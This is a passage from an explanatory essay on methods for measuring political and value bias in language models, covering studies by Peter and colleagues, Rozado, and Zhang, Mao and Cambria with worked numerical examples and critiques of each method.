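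The left side is the logarithm of the odds. On the right, $\alpha$ is the starting level for base models. $X_{\text{post}}$ is 1 for a post-trained model of similar size and 0 otherwise, and $X_{\text{large}}$ is defined the same way for a larger post-trained model. The last two terms account for some model families and wordings producing a topic more often than others. The two $\beta$ values show how much each kind of post-trained model differs from the base version.

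Renewable energy gained the most, with a $\beta$ of 3.8 for large models. This multiplies the odds of the topic appearing by $e^{3.8} \approx 44.7$. Peter and colleagues describe the topic as about 44.7 times more likely to appear, but the change in probability depends on how likely the topic was to begin with.

| Answers that mention the topic before | After multiplying the odds by 44.7 | Increase in frequency |
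|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 31 times |
| 10% | 83% | 8 times |
| 50% | 98% | 2 times |

The shift is large in every row, but it is nowhere near 45 times unless the topic was extremely rare to begin with.

Post-training made social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy less common. One answer from a base version of Gemma 2 described climate change as "a social and economic justice problem" and included a call for a fair transition. The post-trained version's answer recommended renewable energy and carbon capture. The commercial models mostly showed the same pattern, but their answers mentioned nuclear energy and carbon pricing more often.

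The researchers repeated the test with poverty and homelessness. Mentions of universal basic income became more common ($\beta$ = 3.3) and mentions of reforming landlords' practices less common (−3.1). If half of the base models' answers had mentioned landlords, a $\beta$ of −3.1 would reduce that share to about 4%. A left-right score might not have shown this change, because basic income and tougher rules for landlords both appeal mainly to the left.

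The study convincingly shows that post-training changes which solutions models mention. It is harder to tell whether the change is a slant, because the study measures it against a base model, which reproduces whatever was common in its training text and so is not neutral. Peter and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline doesn't measure the quality of the topics, and that some exclusions may be desirable.

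The prompt format may also explain part of the effect. The prompts asked for a single sentence, and the researchers observed that post-trained models wrote shorter, more technical answers. A shorter sentence has room for fewer solutions, so models leave out the less popular ones first. Many prompts also asked for a "concrete" solution, which makes models more likely to suggest wind farms than a new economic system. Asking models to rank five solutions would show whether they have stopped mentioning the suppressed topics or only rank them lower.

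### Comparing a model's vocabulary with that of politicians

Rozado compared the words that models and American legislators use. From speeches in Congress, he took 1,000 two-word terms that Democrats used much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and 1,000 that Republicans used much more, such as "southern border" and "tax increases". He then had models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and compared how often the models used each term with how often each party did.

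His measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), is zero when two sets of frequencies are identical and rises as they differ. If $M$, $D$ and $R$ are the frequencies for the model, the Democrats and the Republicans, the score is

$$\text{JSD}(M, D) - \text{JSD}(M, R)$$

and a negative result means that the model writes more like a Democrat. As a miniature example, take only the terms "estate tax" and "death tax". Say that Democrats use "estate tax" 80% of the time, Republicans 20% and the model 60%. The two divergences are 0.035 and 0.125, so the model scores −0.09.

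All the conversational models that Rozado tested were closer to the Democrats. To check the method, he applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' political leanings by AllSides, a company that rates media bias.

This correlation is good evidence that partisan vocabulary can rank news outlets, but much weaker evidence about models. One reason is that news outlets choose their own subjects, and an outlet that runs many stories about the southern border will use that phrase often. Rozado chose the subjects for the models, including voting rights, and "voting rights" is on the Democratic list of terms. A model that recommended stricter voting rules would still be classed as Democratic by this measure.

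Rozado raises the possibility that Democrats' terms are more common in everyday language. If ordinary people say "estate tax" 60% of the time, then a model that talks like them scores −0.09 in the example, even if it has no political preference. He calls this explanation speculative, but it fits his results for two models given extra training on political texts, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic terms, while RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican ones. If a deliberately right-wing model scores close to zero, then zero is probably not the political centre. Alternatively, LeftwingGPT may just be the more extreme of the two.

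Comparisons between models are more trustworthy because every model wrote about the same subjects. Base models leaned the same way as conversational ones but much less, which suggests that post-training has some effect on vocabulary. But Rozado warns that base models often write incoherently, which could hide a stronger lean.

A stricter version of the test would use only pairs of terms for the same thing, so the subject could not affect the score. It would also compare the models' outputs with text written by people with no stake in the dispute, such as court reporters or reference librarians, instead of placing zero halfway between two parties.

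Rozado also measured tone by having GPT-4o-mini rate texts about 290 public figures as positive, neutral or negative. Conversational models wrote more positively about figures on the left. Measuring tone avoids the problem with vocabulary but has the same weakness as paired prompts about Obama and Reagan, because the figures on each side may have done different things.

### Similarity to left-wing and right-wing news

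Word counts cover only the chosen words, whereas an embedding represents the whole text. It is a long list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings as vectors and is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, used this method on news about 1,018 political events. Four models (Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT) wrote neutral summaries of reports from centrist outlets. The researchers then measured how similar each summary was to a left-leaning and a right-leaning article about the same event.

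Most summaries were about equally similar to both. Gemini's were slightly closer to the right-leaning articles than the other models' were, and the largest difference, between Gemini and GPT, was 0.005. Chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in 1,000 studies, but only because the sample was large. The standardised difference $d$ was 0.14. If the differences follow a normal distribution, Gemini's summary was more right-leaning than GPT's for about 56% of the events, where 50% would mean no difference, and readers would not notice a gap that small. The order does match the survey in which readers saw less left-wing slant in Google's models than in OpenAI's.

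The study is unclear about which side's reporting the better summaries resembled more. Zhang and colleagues write that the summaries most similar to both sides were closer to the right's reporting, but in the next sentence they conclude that the better summaries aligned more with the left's.

A more basic problem with the method is that two texts can be similar because they share a subject, a length or a style, and embeddings often put a claim and its denial close together. A summary could resemble a right-leaning article because both mention the same police statement. If the right-leaning outlet reported the event more fully, every accurate summary would be more similar to its article. Researchers could test the measure's sensitivity by adding slants of known size to the summaries, as they would to test a grader. If moving 40 words from one side to the other changes the similarity by less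 than 0.005, the method is not sensitive enough for this purpose.

### Values outside party politics

None of these comparisons would help analyze a model's answer to the user who is deciding between a job abroad and caring for her grandmother, because neither party has its own vocabulary for that decision. Peter and colleagues point out that research on the values in models' answers mostly sorts those values by the nationality or political orientation of the groups that hold them. The reasons a model gives are a better starting point for finding out how it weighs freedom against family duty.

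A researcher could collect several hundred of a model's answers to requests for advice and extract every sentence that gives a reason. A grader would name the value behind each reason in a few words, such as "keeping a promise" or "personal growth". Software would then group similar labels, people would check the groups, and the researcher would count how many answers appeal to each value.

Justifications that recur almost word for word are also worth looking for. A model might tell many users that they can't look after others unless they look after themselves first. If that sentence appears in answers about ageing parents, difficult friends and unpaid overtime, across many wordings of the prompt, it reflects a tendency of the model rather than one user's request. Justifications are more informative than single words like "fairness", which a tenant and a landlord can use to support opposite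 conclusions.

A researcher could use this method to test Hagendorff's observation that developers' guidelines leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity. The test would need a comparison, such as advice on the same problems from people in several countries, because the right number of appeals to loyalty is not obvious.

A ranking of values across all real conversations mostly describes what people use the model for. If most users want help with computer code, for example, values like accuracy and efficiency will be the most common, and loyalty will be rare because few people ask about it. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing values within one kind of request or by using paired prompts.

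A count also doesn't show how much weight a value carries. "Your family matters, but in the end it is your life" mentions family duty and personal freedom once each, and freedom wins. Take 100 invented answers to the user with the job offer:

| | Family duty | Personal freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention the value | 95 | 95 |
| Answers whose advice follows it | 15 | 80 |

The second row shows that the model usually tells people to go, although the first row alone would make it look perfectly balanced. The other five answers give no advice. An answer can also praise values such as honesty or kindness without giving anything up, so these may rank near the top of a list even if they never determine the advice.

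To measure how much weight a model gives to different values, researchers need to present situations in which values conflict and vary the stakes. They could start with a grandmother who would like a weekly visit, then make her need daily help, then make the user the only relative who can provide it, recording at each step the share of answers that advise the user to stay. If one model switches to advising this when the grandmother needs daily help and another only when nobody else can care for her, the second gives more weight to the user's freedom, even if both mention family duty in every answer. The result might be different for a sick friend or a family business, so a single dilemma is not enough to rank a model's values in general.
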